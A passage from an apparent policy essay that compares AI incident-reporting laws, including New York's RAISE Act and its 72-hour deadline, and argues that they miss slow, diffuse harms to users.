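
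New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The shorter deadline doesn't help with harms that take months to become visible.

Only the European duty could plausibly cover a diffuse harm, and only if the harm is serious and someone has already shown that it exists. None of these three laws requires a company to regularly ask its users how they are, or to give an outside panel the usage figures needed to calculate a rate.
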